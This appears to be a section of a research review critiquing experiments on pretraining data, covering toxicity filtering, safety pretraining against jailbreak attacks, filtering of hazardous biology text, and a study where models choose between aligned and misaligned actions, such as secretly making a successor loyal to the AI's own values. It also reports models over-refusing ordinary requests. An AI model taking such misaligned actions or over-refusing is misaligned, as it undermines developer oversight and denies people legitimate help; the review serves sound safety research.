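Removing toxic text from a corpus also leaves it with shorter documents, less informal dialect and fewer discussions of sexuality. To isolate the effect of toxicity, an experimenter would have to replace the removed documents with non-toxic ones of the same length, in the same dialects and on the same subjects.

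### Toxicity before and after later training

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output right after pretraining. Most people now use models that have been trained further, and the effect of toxic data can look very different in those models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 1 billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist abuse. They used an additive design, holding the amount of C4 constant and raising the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They ran two seeds per mixture.

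They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which finds the parts of the network whose activity best distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then shifts that activity in the harmless direction as the model generates text. They also tried SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. The table gives Perspective scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

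| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it is less toxic. This can happen because pretraining data can affect both the starting level of toxicity and how much of it a treatment removes. On ToxiGen, 4chan text raised the starting level by 8 points, but weak steering then removed 33 points from the 4chan model and only 5 from the clean one. Whether 4chan text appears to make models more or less toxic therefore depends on whether a researcher tests them before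 or after treatment.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs to be trained on enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other things. Networks have to store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap. Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute dot product between its direction and any other feature's direction, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is complete overlap. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, adding examples of a feature that was rare in the training data made it less entangled. In the larger models, simple classifiers using the network's internal activity identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately with 25% 4chan in the training data than with none. This result fits the explanation, but the gain is small compared with the differences in the table.

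The same nominal steering strength did more damage to the 4chan model. Strong steering raised its prediction error on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's error rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Comparing the models at similar error is therefore fairer than comparing them at the same strength. With medium steering, the 4chan model had an error of 2.85 and scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, far better than the clean model's 19.8 under strong steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same comparison gives 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean model, so the advantage disappears.

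The DPO results are the best evidence for the claim. The two models had almost the same error, 2.73 and 2.71, and the 4chan model was less toxic by 11 points on one test and 17 on the other. The gains after SFT are only about 2 points on each test, which could easily be noise. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a gap of about one and a half standard errors.

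### Extra tokens or greater variety

The 4chan models also trained for longer and on a wider range of text, so either difference could explain the gain. Extra training is the less likely explanation. The model with 10% 4chan data trained on only about 2 billion more tokens than the clean one, and it was no better at predicting ordinary text. Training also got longer as Li and colleagues added more 4chan data, but toxicity after DPO was lowest at 10% to 15% and rose again at 20%. The paper compares models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%.

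Greater variety in the training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Forum posts, unlike C4's web pages, are short, informal and written in reply to other people. They also cover subjects that C4 lacks. ToxiGen's toxic prompts are about 13 demographic groups, including sexual minorities, and Dodge and colleagues showed that C4's word filter removes many harmless documents that mention sexual orientation. 4chan users discuss such groups constantly, though hatefully. Perhaps a model only needs to have read more about these groups, in any tone, before DPO can teach it to write about them politely.

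The experiment has no arm that could test this. An equal amount of additional C4 would control for the length of training, as the language-only arms of Petty and colleagues did for code. An equal amount of polite forum discussion about the same groups would control for topic and format. If DPO worked as well after the polite discussion as after 4chan, toxicity would not be the cause of the improvement. Until someone runs these controls, the result supports keeping some 4chan-like text under this recipe, but it doesn't show that the abuse itself helps.

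### Rewriting instead of deleting

Toxic 4chan posts are now fairly easy to rewrite politely. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 post-and-reply pairs from the forum's politics board, removing the toxicity while keeping any useful information. Such rewrites would make a good synthetic matched control for Li and colleagues' experiment, although 100,000 pairs is far less text than the billions of tokens they added.

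Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used rewriting on a much larger scale. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with the published settings of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, including its batch size and learning-rate schedule. For their main comparison, they list the kinds of data in each arm but not the token totals, so the size of the refill is uncertain. They gave web documents a harm score from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks or the context. The researchers turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned these dialogues into articles of moral education.

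Maini and colleagues ran SFT on data that included safety examples, fine-tuned the model further on school mathematics, and then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
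| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Attack success falls further, to 8.4%, when the researchers also mark unsafe passages with a special tag in pretraining and make the model avoid text likely to lead to that tag.

Only the first two rows test deletion, which seems to have made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point gap could also come from the loss of varied text or from the random seed. Tice and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that toxic text in pretraining leads to safer models. This reading is generous because the safest models in the table were trained on rewritten text instead of the toxic originals.

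Moral education brought the smallest gain of the three steps in Maini and colleagues' figures, although they say it brought the largest. Adding the rewritten documents lowered attack success by 10.2 points, the refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1. Moral education came last, when the model had already been trained on many refusals on the same subjects, so it might have had a larger effect if it had come first.

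Rewriting keeps the topic of a document but changes nearly everything else. One example in the paper starts as an image-gallery page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and becomes a long conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The rewriting changes the harm score, but also the genre, the length and the author, which is now a language model trained to behave well. Any of these changes could make later safety training more effective. As a control, the same model could rewrite harmless documents in the same formats. This would show how much of the 10-point gain depends on the treatment of harmful subjects.

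The refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, so their effect is best understood as early training in refusal. A model can also make attacks less successful by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and found that the safety-pretrained model was more helpful on them than the standard one.

The result again depended on when attack success was measured. Right after safety training, the attack success rate was near zero for all the models, so the pretraining data seemed to make no difference. The gap appeared only after the extra fine-tuning on mathematics, which nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate.

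### Follow-up work in 2026

The closest work from 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varies when Maini and colleagues' kinds of safety data enter pretraining and tests whether their effect survives later training. Models were safest under ordinary use when the data was introduced midway through pretraining, but with the tag-avoiding method they were safest when the data was included from the start. A single comparison of models trained with and without such data would not reveal this effect of timing.

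Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, controlled the token budget more tightly. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model checkpoint after about 49 billion tokens of training. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, repeating smaller sources to fill the budget. One source was safety text, consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The others were two kinds of web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, and writing about values and how AI models should behave. All six copies then went through the same SFT and DPO, with three seeds.

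After SFT, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, capability and following instructions. DPO on general preference data then made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the copy with ordinary web text and by 24.0 points for the copy with safety text, a difference of 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds. Extra training can't explain the difference, because the budgets were equal. General discussion of good behaviour can't explain it either, because the writing about values gave little or no protection.

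Lu and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, and the protection appeared only when the safety text came last. The experiment partly checks Li and colleagues' finding by confirming, with equal budgets, that pretraining data can have an effect that appears only after DPO. But the safety text includes critiques along with the harmful drafts, so the experiment doesn't show that abusive text alone would have the same effect.

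Findings about toxicity filtering may also not generalize to other kinds of filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) say that Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that filtering can make correct refusals harder to elicit, although Longpre and colleagues tested recognition, not refusals. But Rathi and Radford's own models, trained with individual medical tokens filtered out, learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

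## Filtering hazardous biology text

Some developers filter pretraining data so that their models won't learn facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. This filtering mainly targets knowledge, which is easier to tie to particular data than a disposition such as politeness or honesty. A specialised fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that never sees them has little chance of learning it, whereas a disposition could come from almost anywhere in the corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also replaced the text they removed more carefully than was done in any of the experiments described so far.

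### Two filters and two refills

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a midtraining stage they call annealing. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, instruction examples and Wikipedia. Tice and colleagues later reused the unfiltered model as a baseline.

The filtering starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the hazardous subjects. This step flags any document that contains at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In web text, the false positives included articles about the economic effects of COVID-19. A classifier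 can then check the flagged documents and clear some of them.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document from both pretraining and annealing. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents and kept another 4.40% that were flagged.

Both filtered models trained on 550 billion tokens, the same number as the unfiltered model. To reach that total, their training ran slightly past one epoch (a full pass through the data), repeating some of the remaining documents. If the flagged documents were of average length, the repeated text came to about 42 billion tokens in pretraining. Repeating documents restored the token count, but the filtered corpus still had less biology text than the unfiltered one.

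For the weak filter's annealing data, O'Brien and colleagues used a better method, topic-matched replacement. They replaced the rejected documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that scientific text stayed about as common as before. If the replacements came from the same 4.40% of documents, each of those appeared about twice on average.

Replacement documents can't exactly match the removed ones when the suspected factor is knowledge, because a document that covers the same facts also teaches them. The replacements therefore come from related subjects. They may not be closely related, since the classifier rejected a document if it estimated that any part had more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

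### Questions that a model can guess

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The questions are meant to be harmless in themselves, so the score is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The test is also easy to game, since always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the answers right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A filter might therefore lower a model's score just by making the model worse at such tricks.

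The researchers made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they showed three other language models the options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still answered correctly, leaving 868. For the second, they showed the model being tested each question without its list of options, computed the probability it gave to each answer separately, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. They left out 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

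Filtering could also have left the models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions. The gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain it.

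### What the two refills can separate

The researchers trained a model for every combination of the two filters in the two stages. Chance is 25% in both hazard columns.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazard proxy, 868 questions | Hazard proxy, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (the strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
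| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (the weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The strong filter lowered the hazard scores by about 8 and 12 points. Shorter training can't be the reason, because the token totals match. But the strong filter also removed a lot of harmless biomedical text, so perhaps the model scored lower because it was trained on too little science of any kind.

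The weak filter tests whether a shortage of science in annealing caused the low scores. Its model had the same pretraining data as the strong filter's model, and the only difference was that its annealing data included the cleared scientific documents. If the shortage had caused the low scores, restoring those documents should have raised them. The score was 1.4 points lower on one version of the test and 2.3 points higher on the other. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these differences are probably noise. Averaged over both versions of the test and both pretraining filters, the hazard score is 30.4% with either annealing filter.

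Both models lost every flagged document in pretraining, so comparing them can't show whether losing the harmless biology there mattered. In the fourth row, the classifier also kept the cleared documents in pretraining, and the hazard scores were about the same. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from removing the documents that the classifier rejected. Each arm is a single model, but four filtered models had similar scores, so the result is less likely to be due to the random seed.

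The weak filter appears to have improved the model's score on general tests by 1.8 points over no filtering. Almost all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores are unstable here. The paper reports 47.1% for the unfiltered model in one place and 51.9% in another, and the extra multiple-choice training raised that score by nearly 10 points. MMLU is more informative. Both models with the keyword filter in annealing scored 43.2%, while the two that kept the cleared documents scored 43.9% and 44.8%. Losing harmless scientific text probably lowered MMLU scores by about a point.

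The model's performance on ordinary biology matters most for judging how selective the filter was. The researchers tested this with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but they show the scores only in a chart. They describe the loss of general knowledge as minor and report no net degradation in subjects outside biology.

The refill made more difference on the 405 guessable questions, which other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 73.3% of them right, the weak-filter model 56.8% and the strong-filter model 49.1%. Putting back harmless science therefore seems to have recovered almost 8 points, although this is only about two standard errors. In the same set of results, the strong filter lowered the score by 12.9 points on the full test and by 8.5 points on the 868 harder questions. Someone who used the full test would have attributed some of the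 effect of losing general scientific background to the loss of hazardous documents.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that some of this problem remains. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite papers on hazardous subjects with false details, then added the results to the annealing data of filtered models. They expected hazard scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The false papers can't have taught the right answers unless the rewriting left some true facts in place. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, the filtered models scored low partly because they were unfamiliar with the subject's language.

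Even so, the filtered models appear to lack the knowledge rather than the ability to use it. They did well on questions about biology papers when the prompt included the paper's abstract. They also still performed worse than the unfiltered model after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for what they call propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request. To test this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one of them trained on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples of compliance. The result fits their suggestion, but these models were also much smaller and had a different filter, so the two experiments differ in more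 than the type of behaviour.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove a document's harmless and hazardous sentences together. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Only about 23% of the documents in their web corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter would therefore discard a lot of non-medical text and still leave many medical passages in the documents it kept.

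They tried two methods. In loss masking, the model reads a medical token but gets no training in predicting it. The training loss for a document becomes

loss = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The medical tokens still help the model predict what follows, so it may learn something about them. In token removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token and the loss on it is masked too, so the model never reads the word. Both methods leave the rest of the document where it was. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes a step further and keeps the hazardous sentences, with a special marker in front of each.

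To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with 3% to 50% of tokens filtered. For the same increase in prediction error on medical papers, token filtering harmed performance on biology papers less than document filtering did. The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical prediction error of the token-removal model, and about 1/30 to match that of the document-filtered model.

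The first of those figures probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge, because token filtering directly prevents training on medical words, and prediction error on medical papers measures how well the model predicts those words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure favours masking. They also test their largest models with questions, where token filtering had a smaller advantage. Models with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, although the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on some of the medical tests. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects.

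The same paper also tests how filtering affects a disposition, refusal. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models, with three seeds, to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalised poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Filtering therefore helped refusal training with only one of the three methods.

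Rathi and Radford think the token-removal model learned to refuse whatever contained words it had not been trained on. The weaker result for loss masking fits this, because the medical words had appeared in that model's input many times. Their filtered models were also bad at distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text, though they could easily distinguish medical text from other text. The refusals may depend on unfamiliarity and have little to do with medicine. A test would be to remove the vocabulary of a harmless subject, such as gardening, and train the model to refuse questions about that subject. If refusal training worked equally well, the medical content of the removed tokens would not be the cause.

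### Documents that slip past the filter

Filters also miss documents, so an arm labelled "without the slice" usually still contains some of it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, built a medical document filter and measured its errors. At the threshold that best balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones, the filter would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. An experiment with that filter would compare a model trained on all of the medical documents with one trained on 15% of them, so the difference would understate their full effect.

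The shortfall can be much larger than 15%, because a model usually learns more from the first documents on a subject than from later ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model's medical knowledge is proportional to the amount of medical text raised to the power 0.3. A model trained with 15% of the text then has 0.15^0.3, or 57%, of the full knowledge, so removing 85% of the documents shows only 43% of the effect of removing them all. Even with 1% of the text left, the model has 25% of the knowledge.

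Glarou and Jaggi cite a finding by Shilov and colleagues (2025) that filtering loses much of its effect when even a few target documents get through, but they did not test this themselves. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their token labels at random and similarly found that when labels were mostly right, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removal is also incomplete when filtering starts late. In Rathi and Radford's models, filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

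A stricter filter removes more of the targeted text but also more of the other text. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of the corpus, which caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the removed documents were medical. At 1 billion parameters, filtering raised the average error on correct answers (the negative log-probability per token) by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions and 0.03 for general ones. Some of the increase for biology is unavoidable because the subject overlaps with medicine, but refilling the corpus with non-medical biology text might have reduced it. The filtered models also predicted the remaining kinds of web text slightly better than the unfiltered models did, probably because they had trained on more of it.

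DETER addresses text that gets through the filter. Every 50 training steps, it adds a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's prediction error on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. Because the extra step is a second intervention, the DETER model's results can't show the effect of removing the documents by itself.

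These fine-tuning results also show a problem with using prediction error to measure knowledge. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model's error on medical papers after fine-tuning on only 0.12 million tokens. But its error on medical questions had not improved, and was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 before fine-tuning. The model had probably picked up the style and common vocabulary of medical papers without learning much medicine. When a filter removes such papers, some of the rise in prediction error likewise comes from the model not learning their style.

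Information can also leak in through documents that a filter correctly classes as something else. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of text, with the same number of steps and tokens in every arm. Their widest filter removed viral proteins and also non-viral proteins that closely resemble them. Filtering harmed viral predictions more in larger models, while prediction error on other proteins hardly changed. But for a 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the lost accuracy in predicting viral sequences, so the average across viral proteins is a poor guide to how filtering affected predictions for most viruses.

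## Filtering and adding text about AI

Much of what people write about artificial intelligence describes machines that go wrong. Films show computers turning on their crews, and researchers publish papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Language models train on this text, and developers then tell them that they are AI systems. A model may therefore come to behave like the AI systems in its training data, which Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment. They tested this idea by removing text about AI from some models' pretraining data and adding more of it to others'. They measured a disposition, since the models only had to choose between two actions.

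### The questions, the filter and the added documents

The models have 6.9 billion parameters and a basic budget of 550 billion tokens, the same as those of O'Brien and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions, 2,671 of them from essays and podcast transcripts about AI risk and 1,503 from a textbook on the subject. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, so random guessing gives 50%.

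A strong model can usually identify the right answers easily. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. For a small model straight out of pretraining, the score mostly shows what the model predicts an AI would do, but doesn't establish what the model itself would do with real tools and a long task.

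The filter is a blocklist with two kinds of rule. One removes any document that mentions a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, an AI company, an AI safety organisation, or a technical term such as "transformer". The other removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of misaligned AI and similar conflicts while removing less than 10% of the corpus. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

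Such a broad list also flags much other text. The flagged documents were mainly about science, software, biology, and military or government matters. One was a podcast transcript that advertised a course on networking and then speculated about war between humans and another intelligent species. The researchers refilled the corpus with a random resample of the remaining documents, which restored the number of tokens but not the mix of topics. The filtered model was therefore trained on less text about technology in general, and the filter also removed neutral and favourable descriptions of AI.

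Language models wrote the added documents. For each article-sourced question, they wrote about 2,800 in which an AI takes the aligned action in a similar scenario and about 2,800 in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and they explain why the AI chose as it did. The textbook questions have no such documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new scenarios. An arm with documents added throughout received 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining, about 1% of each stage. Because the design is additive, the total grew from 550 billion to 555.5 billion tokens.

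### The two-by-two comparison

Four of the arms cover every combination of whether the data was filtered and whether aligned documents were added. The table gives the rates of misaligned choices on the article-sourced questions before any post-training.

| | No added documents | Aligned documents added | Effect of adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 9.2% | −35.5 points |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 4.2% | −26.7 points |
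| Effect of filtering | −13.8 points | −5.0 points | |

Filtering lowered the rate by 13.8 points without the aligned documents and by 5.0 points with them. Someone who saw only the left column would greatly overestimate how much filtering would help a developer who also plans to add aligned documents. Adding the documents had a much larger effect than filtering in both rows.

The separate effects of the two interventions add up to 49.3 points, but the unfiltered rate was only 44.7%. Because a rate can't fall below zero, the combined effect had to be smaller than the sum, so the difference is not evidence that one intervention makes the other partly redundant.

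Comparing odds avoids this floor. The odds of a misaligned choice are its probability divided by the probability of an aligned one, so 44.7% corresponds to odds of 0.81. On the article-sourced questions, filtering divided the odds by 1.8 without the aligned documents and by 2.3 with them, so on this scale it worked slightly better in combination. On the textbook questions, filtering lowered the rate from 39.6% to 21.7% without the documents, dividing the odds by 2.4, and from 5.9% to 4.0% with them, dividing the odds by 1.5. Because the two sets of questions give opposite results, the data don't settle whether the interventions overlap.

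Post-training removed most of the benefit of filtering. Tice and colleagues put every model through the same SFT and DPO, then tested it with a prompt that explained how to answer but didn't describe the model's identity. Without the aligned documents, filtering lowered the rate from 34.9% to 30.8%. With the aligned documents, the filtered model was slightly worse, at 15.6% compared with 13.2% for the unfiltered model.

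### A baseline from another project

The 13.8-point effect of filtering is also less well controlled than the 5.0-point one. The unfiltered model without added documents started from O'Brien and colleagues' checkpoint, while Tice and colleagues pretrained the filtered model themselves. They followed the earlier settings closely, but the two runs may differ in data order and other details. The 5.0-point effect comes from comparing two models that Tice and colleagues pretrained, both with the same kind and amount of documents added. On the textbook questions, the measured effect is 1.9 points in this better-matched comparison and 17.9 points in the comparison with the older checkpoint.

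The baseline also stands out in a way that has no obvious connection with text about AI. Of the models that the researchers compared, it had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. Averaging over both answer orders doesn't fully remove the effect of this habit. Suppose a model answers a share b of the questions by always taking the first option, and on the rest picks the misaligned action at a rate m. Its average score over both orders is

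b/2 + (1 − b)m,

which is closer to 50% than m is. Most prompts led models to choose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model at 60% would have b = 0.2, and if its m were the filtered model's 30.9%, it would score 34.7%. Position bias of that size could therefore account for about 4 of the 13.8 points.

Each arm has only one seed, and the paper's error bars show variation across prompts, not between training runs. If the standard deviation between seeds were 4.9 points, a 13.8-point gap between two single runs would be two standard deviations of the difference. That much variation between seeds would be surprising for an average over thousands of questions, but van der Wal and colleagues did find occasional runs that went badly wrong.

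The evidence for an effect of the aligned documents is much stronger. The researchers added them to both filtered and unfiltered data, at three points in training, and all six models scored between 0.9% and 9.2% on the article-sourced questions. Such a consistent drop could not plausibly come from an unlucky seed, a reshuffled corpus or 1% more tokens.

### Did the filtered model know what an AI was?

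The filter removed descriptions of misbehaviour and also much of the other text from which a model could learn how AI systems behave. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in TRAIT, a personality test in which a model answers how it would respond to everyday situations as an AI. Each question has four options, two of which indicate a strong form of the trait, so random answers would score 50% on average. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, which pushed its scores towards 50%.

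Chance is also 50% on the main test, but filtering moved the score further from chance, from 44.7% to 30.9%, so random answering can't explain the improvement. Ignorance of AI still might, because a model that knows little about AI may draw on what it has read about people in responsible jobs, who are usually supposed to report security flaws and obey their supervisors.

After post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34.9% of the time with instructions alone and 41.0% when the prompt also said that it was an AI assistant. The filtered model barely changed, going from 30.8% to 31.4%. The difference was larger on the textbook questions, where the rate rose by 9.6 points for the unfiltered model and 1.1 for the filtered one. A baseline that was simply worse on every question would not get worse in this way when told it was an AI assistant, so this is fairly good evidence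 that the unfiltered model had learned something unfavourable about AI assistants. The size of the effect could still vary between seeds.

The label doesn't show whether the filtered model had a better idea of AI assistants or hardly any idea of them. Topic-matched replacement, in which the experimenters refill the corpus with neutral accounts of what AI systems do, would help distinguish the two. The model would keep its knowledge of the subject and lose mainly the stories of misbehaviour, so any remaining improvement would be much easier to attribute to their removal.

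### Opposite choices in the same scenarios

The aligned and misaligned documents are better controls for each other than either baseline is for them. Tice and colleagues generated both sets from the same scenarios and prompt template, changing only which action the AI takes and which it rejects. The two arms therefore have almost the same topics, formats and number of added tokens. This is about as close as a synthetic matched control gets, though the texts may still differ in tone because human and machine writers tend to describe honest and deceptive choices differently.

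The closest comparison is between the two models that received the documents only in midtraining, because they started from the same pretrained checkpoint. The model given aligned documents chose the misaligned action 6.0% of the time, and the model given misaligned documents chose it 67.2% of the time. On the textbook questions, for which the researchers wrote no documents, the rates were 4.3% and 59.8%. The behaviour the documents describe clearly affected the models' choices.

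How much either set differs from having no documents at all is harder to interpret. When the researchers added documents throughout training, the aligned set lowered the rate by 35.5 points and the misaligned set raised it by only 6.1. Tice and colleagues see a practical lesson in how much good examples helped. But both sets also gave the models a great deal of careful writing about AI, oversight and difficult choices. Let t be the effect of that shared content and d the effect of the action itself, and suppose, for simplicity, that d has the same size in both directions. Then

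aligned rate = baseline + t − d, and misaligned rate = baseline + t + d.

The average of the two rates is 30.0%, so t is −14.7 points and d is 20.8. On this reading, any discussion of these dilemmas lowers the rate by about 15 points, whichever action the AI takes. But t could also be zero, and good examples could have a larger effect than bad ones. The two document sets alone can't distinguish these explanations.

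A third set of documents, covering the same scenarios but leaving out the AI's decision, could separate the effect of the decision from the effect of the scenarios. None of the arms in the paper's tables includes such documents. An arm in which human employees face the same dilemmas and behave well would also show whether the models learned about AI in particular or about good conduct in general.

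The value of the opposed sets is clearest on PIQA, an unrelated test that asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. After post-training, the unfiltered baseline scored 66%, the model with aligned documents throughout scored 55%, and the model with misaligned documents throughout scored 54%. Both models scored 58% when the documents came only in midtraining, and 63% when they came at the very end. Since the drop was about the same with either set, the good behaviour in the aligned documents did not cause it. Adding documents may not lower scores in general either, because models with filtered data and aligned documents scored 64% to 69%.

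### Early and late insertion

The same documents can appear to have opposite effects depending on when in training they are added. Tice and colleagues added the documents throughout training in one pair of arms and only during midtraining in another. In a third pair, they trained the finished midtrained model on another billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data. The table gives rates on the article-sourced questions for unfiltered models. The last column is for tests with instructions only.

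| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5B | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5B | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 0.5B | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5B | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5B | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.5B | 0.9% | 15.2% |

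Adding documents about misaligned AI made the final model 8 points safer in the first misaligned arm but about 10 points worse in the later arms. A researcher who had run only the first arm and one who had run only a later arm would have described their experiments in the same way but found opposite effects.

The arms differ in more than when the synthetic documents were added. Those with documents throughout were trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the others. They also came from new pretraining runs with reshuffled data, while the late arms continued from the same checkpoint as the baseline. In the last stage, synthetic documents made up half the data instead of 1%, and the learning rate rose again to its midtraining peak before falling to zero. The amount of synthetic text, its concentration, the learning rate and the starting model could each have affected the results.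 To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter would have to add the same half-billion tokens early in one run and late in another, keeping the other data and the learning-rate schedule the same.

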